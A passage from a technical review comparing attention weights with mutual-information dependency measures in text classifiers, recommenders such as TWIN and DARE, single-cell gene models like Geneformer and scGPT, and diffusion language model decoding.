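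Some of the errors reflect real statistical dependence. In one sentence, conditional MI linked "or" to "either", which predict each other well but have no direct link in the annotation. A head that attended from "or" to "either" would match the statistics of the text but be marked wrong against the grammatical annotation. Zhang and Hashimoto treat such cases as differences in what "dependence" means. Hoover and colleagues, however, conclude that statistical dependence, as these models estimate it, does not predict grammatical links well.

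#### Using these statistics as a reference for attention

Many of the strongest dependencies in these matrices are between adjacent words, so comparisons with attention should score these separately from longer-range dependencies, as Hoover and colleagues do in their comparison with grammar.

The reference also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. If it is the model whose attention is under study, the reference is not independent of that model. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that a model's estimate of conditional MI is close to the true value if its predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, which is a reason to use a separate, more accurate model. But the choice of model still makes a large difference in practice. The CPMI trees of the models that Hoover and colleagues tested shared only 25–48% of their links with one another, so a head could match one model's reference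 well and another's poorly.

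## Text classifiers and recommenders: attention and information about the label

The statistics discussed so far measure how strongly the parts of an input depend on one another, which suits a language model because it predicts the words of the text itself. A text classifier predicts a label that is not part of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. "San" and "Francisco" have high mutual information (MI) with each other, but neither word helps predict that label. The classifier's attention is better compared with the MI between each input item and the label.

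Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and "awful" occurs in 18% of the negative reviews and 2% of the positive ones. A review that contains the word then has a 90% chance of being negative. But the MI between the word's presence and the label is only 0.04 nats, because it is an average over all reviews and 90% of them don't contain the word. This MI can therefore understate how much attention a rare word should get where it occurs.

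The classifiers in this section have only one row of attention weights per text, so the comparison is between two lists rather than two matrices. An encoder turns the words into vectors called hidden states, the attention module gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer predicts the label from their weighted average.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers often displayed these weights as heat maps over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

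For the first test, Jain and Wallace measured how strongly the prediction responds to each word (the gradient) and how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Most of their models used a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradients, meaning the two rankings agreed on just over two thirds of word pairs. The correlation was about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected that the BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state, so a weight on the hidden state at "waste" is not a weight on the word itself.

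For the second test, they searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the result. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the most attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in a model with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84–90% of texts, depending on the dataset. They also removed items in order of attention until the decision changed. In most models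 with an encoder, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer removals for over half of the texts. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

#### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also noted that some of the datasets hardly require attention. On AG News, a model with uniform weights had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention, so changing the weights there could not reveal much.

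They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, although the attention could not move as far from the original as in the per-text search. To find out whether the new weights were as useful as the old ones, they gave both to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film review sentences | IMDb reviews |
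|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a model that had not learned them, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on the anemia notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. The alternative weights are a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful account of how the model reached its prediction, but they do not rule out attention as a plausible account.

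### Attention and information about the output

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, brought mutual information into this debate. Like Serrano and Smith, they studied the hidden states and not the words. Their method has four steps:

1. Rank the hidden states of each test text by attention weight.
2. Group the hidden states by rank, so that the first group holds the most attended state of every text, the second group the next most attended, and so on.
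3. Sort the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors, because one cannot count how often a continuous vector occurs. For tasks with two classes, sort the model's output scores into five clusters as well.
4. Calculate the MI between cluster and output for each rank.

If attention follows information, the MI should fall from each attention rank to the next. Wen and colleagues measured this with a weighted Kendall correlation, in which ordering errors among the highest attention weights count most.

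The MI values are too high. For one dataset, with 200 clusters, five output groups and 1,725 test sentences, the bias formula for counts gives an upward bias of 0.23 nats. This bias has little effect on the order of the ranks as long as each rank has about the same number of texts and occupied clusters.

Unlike the earlier references, this one also uses the model's own prediction as the "output", not the true label. A classifier that was usually wrong could still have a perfect correlation. The result therefore concerns how attention relates to information inside the model, and is only indirect evidence about dependencies in the training data.

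#### Which attention types agreed

Wen and colleagues combined three types of attention with three encoders on 11 datasets. These are the averages over all datasets and encoders:

| Attention type | How it scores a hidden state | Weighted Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a small network with one nonlinear layer | 0.80 |
| Deep | a network with several layers | 0.74 |
| Scaled dot product | a dot product | 0.45 |

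Additive attention with a BiLSTM encoder had the highest average, 0.92, and the type of attention that transformers use had the lowest. Seven of the datasets have no query, so Wen and colleagues used one learned vector as the query for every text in them, which means this was not quite a test of transformer attention.

The correlation of 0.92 is compatible with the 0.37 of Jain and Wallace, who average correlations within single texts. Wen and colleagues first average over texts and then compute one correlation per dataset. Attention can track information well on average but poorly in many individual texts. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not connected the hidden states to the input words, the link that Jain and Wallace identified as the problem.

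Agreement was worse in models whose attention weights were nearly equal, so small differences decided the ranking. When Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a version that tends to produce more uneven weights, the correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models.

#### Fixing the attention or the hidden states

A high correlation could arise even if attention did not learn to give informative states more weight. The output depends on the weighted average, so the encoder might learn to put useful information wherever the weights happen to be large. Wen and colleagues tested this on the BiLSTM with additive attention. When they fixed the attention weights and trained everything else from scratch, the correlation fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70 from values close to 1. When they fixed the hidden states and trained a new attention module, the correlation stayed the same or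 rose slightly.

The second result is good evidence that the attention module learns to find the informative states. The first is harder to interpret, because Wen and colleagues describe the fixed weights as a constant. If all positions had the same weight, there was no ranking to compare, and the drop is weak evidence about the encoder. If the weights were unequal but frozen, the drop shows that the encoder mostly did not move information to the heavily weighted positions.

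Wen and colleagues also trained models to attend differently while making the same predictions, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which they take as a sign of robustness. But it also means two models with quite different attention can both pass the test, probably because a BiLSTM spreads information about the label over many hidden states. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model attends to the words that are most informative in the data.

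### Where the debate stands

Later work has mostly moved away from a yes-or-no answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to measure the importance of input words when other methods exist for that purpose. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) changed the model instead. Attention in an ordinary LSTM was often a poor guide to which hidden states mattered, but it became a good one after training made the hidden states more different from one another. This supports the view that mixing in the encoder causes much of the problem.

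According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side has definitive theoretical support. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) combines attention with established explanation methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention maps as unreliable causal explanations of a decision.

The early studies used recurrent classifiers, but Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on the attention of small language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention to these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model and showed signs of worsening in the larger Llama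 model, while gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not control it. Their evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while their main tests of behavior involved distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also applied the same bonus to every head, so effects in individual heads may have cancelled out.

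### What past clicks reveal about the next one

Recommenders allow a more direct comparison with the training data. They predict whether a user will click on a target item, given the items the user clicked on before. The query is computed from the target and the keys from the past clicks, so each prediction again has one row of attention.

In *Temporal Interest Network for User Response Prediction*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2023) defined a reference for this row as the MI between whether the user's p-th most recent action involved an item of a certain category and whether the user responds to a target item of a given category. For example, if 40% of users who click on a pair of shoes looked at shoes immediately before, compared with 5% of users who do not click, and the two groups are equally large, the MI is 0.097 nats. If the figures for the tenth most recent action are 15% and 5%, the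 MI is only 0.014 nats.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in Amazon review histories, where past items from the target's own category had the highest mutual information, and older items had less. The scores from three earlier recommenders did not reproduce this pattern. DIN's scores did not decline with age because it ignores the order of past actions, while SASRec and BST gave high scores to many unrelated categories. These scores multiply attention by the length of the vector it weights, so they do not measure attention alone.

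This reference also has limitations. It measures each past click separately, so it includes indirect dependence. If a user looked at shoes five times in a row, each click has high MI with the response, though the last four may add little to the first. MI is also positive when a past click makes the response less likely. The Amazon data contain only items that users reviewed, so Zhou and colleagues had to create the negative examples by substituting random items.

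### The mismatch in TWIN and its diagnosis

*Long-Sequence Recommendation Models Need Decoupled Embeddings* compares this MI with attention itself, using click histories from the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The model, TWIN, handles long histories in two stages. The first stage scores every past click by the dot product of its vector with the target's vector and keeps the highest-scoring clicks, 20 in these experiments. The second stage averages the vectors of the remaining clicks, weighted by the softmax of their scores. Attention errors matter here because a click discarded in the first stage cannot contribute to the prediction.

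TWIN's attention declined with the age of a click, roughly as the MI did. However, it was too high for recent clicks in unrelated categories, so the first stage tended to select recent clicks regardless of category.

The paper traces this to the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent items and categories. TWIN uses the same embedding to calculate attention and to represent the click in the average, so training adjusts it for both purposes. The adjustments for representation were about five times larger than those for attention, and the two had conflicting directions in nearly two thirds of cases.

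A transformer avoids this problem by using separate linear maps for queries, keys and values. Adding such maps to TWIN made its predictions worse on Taobao and in most settings on Tmall. The paper suggests that the maps were too small. In Llama 3.1, a 4,096 × 4,096 map has about 16.8 million parameters for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In a recommender with embeddings of at most 200 dimensions, a map has at most 40,000 parameters for millions of items. In a small language model, separate maps helped only when the embeddings had more than 16 dimensions.

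### Separate embeddings for attention and representation

The solution, DARE (Decoupled Attention and Representation Embeddings), gives every item and category two embeddings. One is used only to calculate attention and the other only to represent the click, so the two training signals no longer interfere.

DARE's attention was visibly closer to the MI, with high weights for clicks in the target's category and lower weights for older clicks. The paper measures the quality of the first stage with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for correct items near the top of the ranking. It treats the clicks with the highest MI as the correct selection. DARE scored 0.812, DIN 0.638 and TWIN 0.555.

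Some of the match comes from the architecture. A vector's dot product with itself tends to be large, so even an untrained model will give more attention to past clicks from the target's category. TWIN has the same property, so this does not explain DARE's lead over TWIN. A variant with separate embeddings for past clicks and targets lacks this property, and it predicted worse than DARE in every setting.

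Predictions improved too. The table gives the AUROC for telling items that users clicked on from random ones:

| Dataset | Embedding dimensions | TWIN | TWIN with separate linear maps | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 16 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| Taobao | 64 | 0.926 | 0.872 | 0.930 |
| Taobao | 128 | 0.931 | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| Tmall | 16 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Tmall | 64 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
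| Tmall | 128 | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.973 |

The gains over TWIN range from 0.001 to 0.010 and shrink as the embeddings grow. According to the paper, even a gain of 0.001 is enough to be profitable. In a five-day test on Tencent's advertising platform, DARE increased the value of sales by 1.47% compared with TWIN. *Practice on Long Behavior Sequence Modeling in Tencent Advertising* (2025) reports the same figure for ads in WeChat Moments, so it is probably describing the same test, not a replication. Separate embeddings also allow the attention embedding to be smaller, and halving its size halved the computation needed for the search with little loss of accuracy.

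The advantage disappears when histories are short. On Amazon data, where users have at most ten past actions on average and the model needs no first stage, DARE had an AUROC of 0.8631 and the model of Zhou and colleagues had 0.8629. The paper does not explain why linear maps fail so badly with small embeddings.

### Whether better attention caused the gain

Here, unlike with the text classifiers, the comparison with MI exposed a specific error. The researchers changed the design in response and could measure the effect on predictions. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, but the redesign changed more than attention.

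DARE has twice as many embeddings as TWIN, but size alone probably does not explain the gain. With two 16-dimensional embeddings per item, DARE nearly equalled TWIN with one 64-dimensional embedding on Taobao and beat it on Tmall. DARE's improved representations are a more serious complication. The weighted average of the selected clicks had higher MI with the true response in DARE than in TWIN, so part of the gain in AUROC may come from better representations rather than better attention.

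DIN's selection of clicks matched the MI better than TWIN's did, but its predictions on Taobao were worse, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.917 at 16 dimensions, so a closer match to the MI does not guarantee better predictions. The evidence that conflicting training signals cause the problem is also mixed. Of the alternatives to DARE tested in the paper, replacing the linear maps with small neural networks reduced the conflict most but gave the worst predictions on Taobao, apparently because the model became hard to train.

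Still, DARE's lead over TWIN was largest when the first stage could keep only a few clicks, and it shrank with shorter histories. This would be expected if better selection contributed to the gain, because selection matters most when the model must discard most of a long history. One could measure that contribution by keeping TWIN's representations unchanged and selecting the clicks with DARE's attention or with the MI itself.

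## Gene networks: attention and co-expression in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of separate cells, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A high count means the gene was very active, or highly expressed, in that cell. Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. Researchers usually measure co-expression with a correlation, which gives a symmetric gene-by-gene dependency matrix. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* instead uses a relative of PMI that compares how often a gene appears in cells where a particular regulator is active with how often it appears overall.

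Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A gene regulatory network is a set of directed links from these factors to their target genes. Co-expression is a poor guide to these links because it also reflects indirect dependence. Two targets of the same factor correlate even if neither affects the other, and in a mixture of cell types, all the genes typical of one type correlate.

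### Why researchers read attention as regulation

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on tens of millions of cells, with genes as tokens. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes, ranked by how far each gene's expression exceeds its typical level, and learns to name genes hidden from the list. For its 316-million-parameter version, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, used about 104 million cells.

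A transcription factor's activity helps predict the activity of its targets, so a model trained to fill in hidden genes could learn to attend from targets to factors. The attention between two genes is easy to average over cells because a gene keeps its identity from cell to cell. According to *scPRINT*, the developers of scGPT proposed building gene networks from attention averaged over cells and over the heads of the last layer. *Foundation models in omics research*, a survey from August 2026, still recommends attention weights as a source of regulatory networks. But a co-expressed gene that regulates nothing can be just as useful for filling in a hidden gene, so attention might reflect co-expression rather than regulation.

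### Predicting the effects of silencing a gene

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most complete test of this practice. Its main data come from an experiment on K562 cells, a human leukemia line, in which researchers silenced 2,024 genes one at a time. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with it, then used AUROC to measure how well the ranking identified the genes whose expression changed. The scores came from layer 13 of Geneformer, averaged over its 18 heads and 2,000 unperturbed cells. Kendiukhov chose this layer in advance because it best matched known regulatory links in brain tissue.

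Across 280 silenced genes, attention had an average AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for the Spearman correlation between the two genes' expression in the same unperturbed cells. That correlation was measured in K562 cells, not in Geneformer's training data, from which Chen and colleagues excluded cancer cells and immortalized cell lines.

Both scores did worse than features of single genes. Ranking the candidates by the variance of their expression gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for average expression and 0.81 for the proportion of cells with no detected RNA. These features produce the same ranking whichever gene was silenced, so they contain no information about which genes regulate which. They work because a change is easier to detect in a gene that is highly expressed and variable. Attention can benefit from the same effect, since a gene that gets high attention scores with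 every other gene will rank near the top whichever gene was silenced.

#### What attention adds

A score can be accurate by itself and still add nothing to simpler features. To test this, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression on the three single-gene features, with and without attention, and evaluated it on silenced genes held out of training. The data contained 559,720 pairs, of which 2.8% showed a change. The features alone had an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. More flexible models and stricter splits of the data gave similarly small changes.

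Kendiukhov also compared each changed gene with five unchanged genes of similar variance, average expression and detection rate. The AUROC of attention fell to 0.609, and adding attention to the single-gene features still did not improve results. The two results are hard to reconcile, because a score that separates well-matched genes should add information to those features. The matching may have been imperfect, or attention scores may not be comparable between silenced genes, which would weaken a single regression fitted to all of them.

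The preprint did not test whether the method could detect regulation that was present. The revised version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, published in July 2026, adds such a test. Kendiukhov simulated cells with 300 genes and known regulatory links, and adding pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation standardized every gene's variance, which made the strongest single-gene feature useless. The test shows that the method detects strong pairwise signals, but not that it would detect a weak one alongside features that already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

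### Equal accuracy with different matrices

The preprint's title says that attention captures co-expression, and the nearly identical AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.703 may seem to confirm it. But two scores can be equally accurate while ranking genes very differently. Take two genes that respond to the silencing, X and Y, and four that do not:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
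| Score 1 | X | a | b | Y | c | d |
| Score 2 | Y | c | d | X | a | b |

Both scores rank a responding gene above a non-responding one in six of eight comparisons, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.54.

Kendiukhov compared the attention and co-expression matrices directly in a separate analysis of scGPT and Geneformer. Their rank correlation was 0.31 to 0.42, so they shared 10–18% of their variance. When the attention came from brain cells and the co-expression from immune cells, the shared variance was below 2%. Noise in both matrices may lower these figures, and Kendiukhov gives no estimate of the highest correlation that the noise would allow. Still, the figures indicate that attention is moderately related to co-expression but is not a copy of it.

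### Known regulatory links

Predicting the effects of silencing a transcription factor is different from identifying the genes it regulates directly. A gene the factor controls may hardly change in expression when the factor is silenced, because other regulators compensate, while many other genes change only indirectly. Kendiukhov therefore also compared attention with TRRUST, a database of published links between transcription factors and their targets.

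In K562 cells, layer 13 identified these links with an AUROC of 0.66. Kendiukhov then predicted each attention score from the expression statistics of the genes involved and tested only the part the prediction did not explain. The AUROC fell to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. The AUROC for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62, a loss of about 9%.

Kendiukhov also controlled for co-expression by removing the part of attention that the correlation between the two genes could explain. By contrast, this left 97% of attention's association with known regulatory links intact. Attention's match with known regulation therefore comes mostly from properties of individual genes and hardly at all from co-expression. Kendiukhov acknowledges this in the preprint's supplement, and the revised title refers to "gene-level features" instead of co-expression.

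The number of known links per gene also matters. A well-studied factor may have dozens of targets in TRRUST, so a score that favors it will do well without identifying any particular target. Kendiukhov shuffled the links while keeping each gene's number of links the same, and attention's AUROC fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. Only that 0.03 difference depends on which genes are linked.

There is some evidence that attention carries more specific information. Geneformer's attention matched TRRUST best at layer 15, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for correlation. For each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets, attention tended to rank the targets above other genes, with an average AUROC of 0.65 at layer 13. In another cell line, however, the average over 54 factors was only 0.56.

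The reference database, TRRUST, can also limit the scores. On 500 brain cells, correlation, mutual information, attention and two algorithms designed to infer gene networks all had AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.526. TRRUST combines links from many tissues, and few of them may be active in the brain.

### Removing the heads that match regulation

If attention to known targets matters for the predictions, disabling the heads with the best match should make them worse. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by their AUROC on TRRUST, set the output of selected heads to zero, and recalculated how well attention predicted the effects of silencing:

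| Heads removed | Change in AUROC (from 0.704) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 best-matching | 0.0000 | no |
| 20 best-matching | −0.0003 | no |
| 50 best-matching | −0.0021 | no |
| 5 worst-matching | +0.0025 | yes |
| 10 random | −0.0029 | yes |
| 20 random | −0.0071 | yes |
| 50 random | −0.0002 | no |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. This contrast is not robust, because removing 50 random heads had almost no effect. If random heads mattered more in general, removing 50 should have done at least as much damage as removing 20. The result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn.

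#### Whether the interventions took effect

An intervention may have no effect because it failed to change anything in the model. Kendiukhov checked for this by comparing the model's internal vectors and output scores with and without several interventions in 2,000 cells. Every intervention changed the internal vectors. One intervention, which replaced the attention of selected heads with uniform weights, changed the output about 23 times as much for ten of the best-matching heads as for ten random ones.

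This shows that the interventions reached the model's output, but the test used attention weights instead, and the baseline of 0.704 is the score of layer 13. If Kendiukhov took all the scores from that layer, nothing done in later layers could change them. Consistent with this, disabling all heads in layer 14 or the feed-forward part of layer 15 left the AUROC exactly the same, while disabling the feed-forward part of layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. The best-matching heads are probably concentrated in late layers, where the match with TRRUST is strongest, whereas random heads come from the whole model. This difference alone could make random heads look more important.

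The large change in output suggests that the best-matching heads matter for the task Geneformer learned. A better test would remove them and measure how often the model still predicts hidden genes correctly.

#### Redundancy

Even a well-designed ablation can leave performance unchanged if other heads carry the same information. Kendiukhov favors this explanation and calls it distributed redundancy. If it is correct, the model may use regulatory information without depending on any particular group of heads.

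An additional experiment on scGPT in the revised version fits this explanation better. Kendiukhov removed 20 of its 96 heads and measured how well the attention still identified TRRUST links:

| Tissue | AUROC before removal | Change, 20 best-matching heads | Average change, 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 |

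Removing heads clearly did damage here, but the best-matching heads were not consistently more important than random ones. The differences were smaller than the variation between random draws.

### Other cells and gene activation

Whether attention or correlation predicts better depends on the experiment. In RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina, attention was clearly better over roughly 1,200 silenced genes. In K562 cells where researchers activated 77 genes instead of silencing them, it was clearly worse:

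| AUROC | K562, silencing | RPE1, silencing | K562, activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 | 0.55 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 | 0.65 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 | – |
| Three single-gene features | 0.895 | 0.942 | – |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 | – |

Attention outperforms correlation in RPE1, but the lead nearly disappears among genes matched on single-gene features, where attention had an AUROC of 0.568 and correlation had 0.561. The lead is therefore not evidence that attention captures regulation. Kendiukhov's explanation is that attention in RPE1 happens to reflect more of what makes a gene's expression likely to change after any intervention.

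Whether attention beats correlation also depends on the list of candidate genes. For the 418 silenced genes that were among the 2,000 most variable, attention trailed correlation by 0.024 with about 3,300 candidates but led by 0.168 when the candidates were limited to those 2,000. Attention may also do better in other layers. In K562, layer 15 beat correlation by 0.04 on held-out silenced genes, but this advantage did not carry over to gene activation.

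### Separating cell states

A regulatory link may be active in only one type of cell, and averaging over all cells dilutes its signal. If two genes correlate at 0.5 in a fifth of the cells and not at all in the others, the correlation over all cells is only about 0.1 by Kendiukhov's approximation. The proposed remedy is Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI). It groups cells with similar internal vectors, calculates a score for each pair of genes within each group, and usually keeps the highest score for each pair.

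Kendiukhov reports that CSSI improved the recovery of known links in brain tissue up to 1.85-fold, measured by F1 on the top-ranked links. The supplement's tables, however, give this ratio for 600 simulated cells in six known states, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. In a test based on real blood cell types, the improvement was 1.16-fold and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

It is also unclear how much CSSI improves attention, because the published procedure calculates correlations within each group of cells. When Kendiukhov applied it to Geneformer's attention in brain cells, the AUROC rose by up to 0.06 in the weaker layers but stayed at 0.694 in layer 13, the best layer. Grouping cells is still a sensible precaution in mixed tissue, but the large gain is not evidence that attention contains hidden regulatory links.

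The evidence that originally motivated CSSI is also mixed. With scGPT, F1 fell in all nine runs when the number of kidney cells rose from 200 to 1,000, but AUROC improved. The F1 values were all close to zero because the data contained only 51 known links among about 3.7 million candidate pairs.

### Other ways to extract regulation from the models

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on attention, but their results suggest that the models contain more regulatory information than attention reveals. In *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, they tested scGPT on several human and mouse datasets with equal numbers of links and non-links. Attention achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.553, compared with 0.5 for chance.

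Their alternative feeds the model artificial expression values and measures how strongly one gene's predicted expression responds to a small change in another's. A small neural network, trained on known links from one dataset, then uses these gradients to predict links in the others. This method scored 0.740 with the same unmodified scGPT, so Qi and colleagues blame the way researchers extract the information, not the model. As with the selected protein heads, the method needs some known links to learn from.

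Part of this success may again come from information about individual genes. A version that used only the sum of the two genes' stored vectors, without measuring how one gene responds to the other, scored 0.662. The gradients did best on links from STRING, a database of many kinds of associations between proteins. On links from experiments that disabled or overactivated genes, the gradients scored 0.571 and attention scored 0.568.

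*Central Dogma Transformer II* reports a more positive result for attention in a model that reads both DNA and gene expression. For one transcription factor, *GFI1B*, 28 of the 100 genes with the highest attention were also among the 100 most affected by an experiment on that factor. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about four among 2,361 genes. But some genes could receive high attention in general and also respond to many interventions, which would produce such an overlap, so the comparison needs the same single-gene baselines as the K562 comparison.

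Kendiukhov has since looked for regulation in the models' internal vectors. In *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (2026), the similarity between two genes' vectors in scGPT raised the AUROC for known regulatory links by 0.027 to 0.122 beyond single-gene expression statistics, depending on the tissue. The gain persisted when either the factors or the targets in the test were new, but it was at most 0.003 when both were new, so the method does not yet generalize to links between new genes.

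## Diffusion language models: attention as a guide to which words can be written together

Some masked diffusion language models use attention as a stand-in for a dependency matrix while they generate text. In training, the model receives texts with a random share of the tokens hidden and predicts each hidden token from the visible ones. To generate an answer, it starts with every token of the answer hidden and fills them in over many steps. It can do this in any order because it has no causal mask. Most of the work below uses two open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

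At each step, the model gives a separate probability distribution for every hidden position. Filling in several positions at once saves time but ignores how the new tokens depend on one another. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hidden words that should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. The model correctly gives each possible word a 50% chance in its position, but if it draws the two words independently, half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". The decoder, the rule that chooses which positions to fill in next, should therefore fill in positions together only when they are nearly independent given the visible text.

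### The error of filling in tokens together

Baule (2026), in *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption*, gives the exact error for a model that has learned the probabilities of the data perfectly. If one step fills in the tokens X₁ to Xₘ, its error is

E = Σ I(Xⱼ; X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁ | visible text), with j from 2 to m.

Each term is the conditional mutual information (MI) between one token and those listed before it. Listing the tokens in a different order changes the terms but not their sum, which is called the total correlation. The total correlation of the two city names is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit. Errors add up across steps, and a step that fills in a single token has no error.

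In the earlier chain A → B → C, with a 20% copying error per link, filling in all three tokens at once loses 0.39 nats of information, about 0.19 from each link. The dependence between A and C adds nothing to this, because B already accounts for it. Filling in A and C together loses 0.07 nats while B is hidden and nothing once B is visible. The loss therefore depends on how strongly the tokens being filled in depend on each other given the visible tokens. Direct dependence instead conditions on all other tokens, including the hidden ones.

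### DAPD: low attention as independence

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, estimate dependence from the attention between hidden positions. Their method, Dependency-Aware Parallel Decoding, scores each pair by averaging the attention in both directions:

sᵢⱼ = ½ (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)

If the score is below a threshold, the method treats the two tokens as independent given all others. The remaining pairs form a graph of direct links.

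#### A test with a known graph

Kim and colleagues tested the scores on sequences of nine symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The first five, X₁ to X₅, are random. The other four are sums, with Yᵢ equal to the remainder of Xᵢ + Xᵢ₊₁ after division by 3. Each sum links three positions directly, which makes 12 links among 36 pairs. They trained 30 small eight-layer models on such data and averaged attention over all heads:

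| Layers used | AUROC for links | Average attention, links ÷ non-links |
|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0.93 | 2.20 |
| All eight | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| First | 0.73 | 1.62 |

Attention can't be following plain MI here, because the plain MI of every pair is zero, as with exclusive or. A preference for neighbors doesn't explain the result either, because ranking the pairs by nearness gives an AUROC of only 0.48.

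However, pairs without a link still received almost half as much attention as linked pairs, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an exact threshold for separating the two is hard to choose. The best layers also differ between models. The first layer matched the graph in Nichani and colleagues' two-layer model, while Kim and colleagues average the last 30% of layers for LLaDA and Dream.

Even the true graph is not an ideal guide to decoding. X₁ to X₅ are independent while the sums are hidden, so a decoder could fill in all five at once and then the four sums, taking two steps and making no errors. The graph links X₁ with X₂ because they become dependent once Y₁ is known. A decoder that never fills in two linked positions together therefore needs at least three steps.

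#### The decoding rule

At each step, DAPD proceeds as follows:

1. Add up each hidden position's scores with all other hidden positions, and multiply the total by the model's confidence, the probability of its most likely token there.
2. Go through the positions from the highest product to the lowest, selecting each one that has no link to a position already selected.
3. Fill in the selected positions, run the model again and rebuild the graph.

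In "The capital of ___ is ___", a link between the two gaps prevents the decoder from writing "France" and "London" in the same step. Starting with highly connected positions removes many links early, so later steps can fill in more tokens. Once fewer than half the tokens are hidden, a shortcut favors positions with more than 90% confidence.

#### Speed and accuracy

The table compares DAPD on LLaDA with Fast-dLLM, which fills in every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A step is one run of the model.

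| Task | Fast-dLLM, score | Fast-dLLM, steps | DAPD, score | DAPD, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated trivia questions | 52.1 | 124 | 52.1 | 66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.8 | 73 | 71.7 | 49 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.2 | 92 | 36.6 | 45 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 20.6 | 42 | 40.4 | 38 |
| Sentences from given words | 78.2 | 27 | 88.2 | 19 |
| Latin squares and Sudoku | 29.6 | 23 | 27.3 | 19 |

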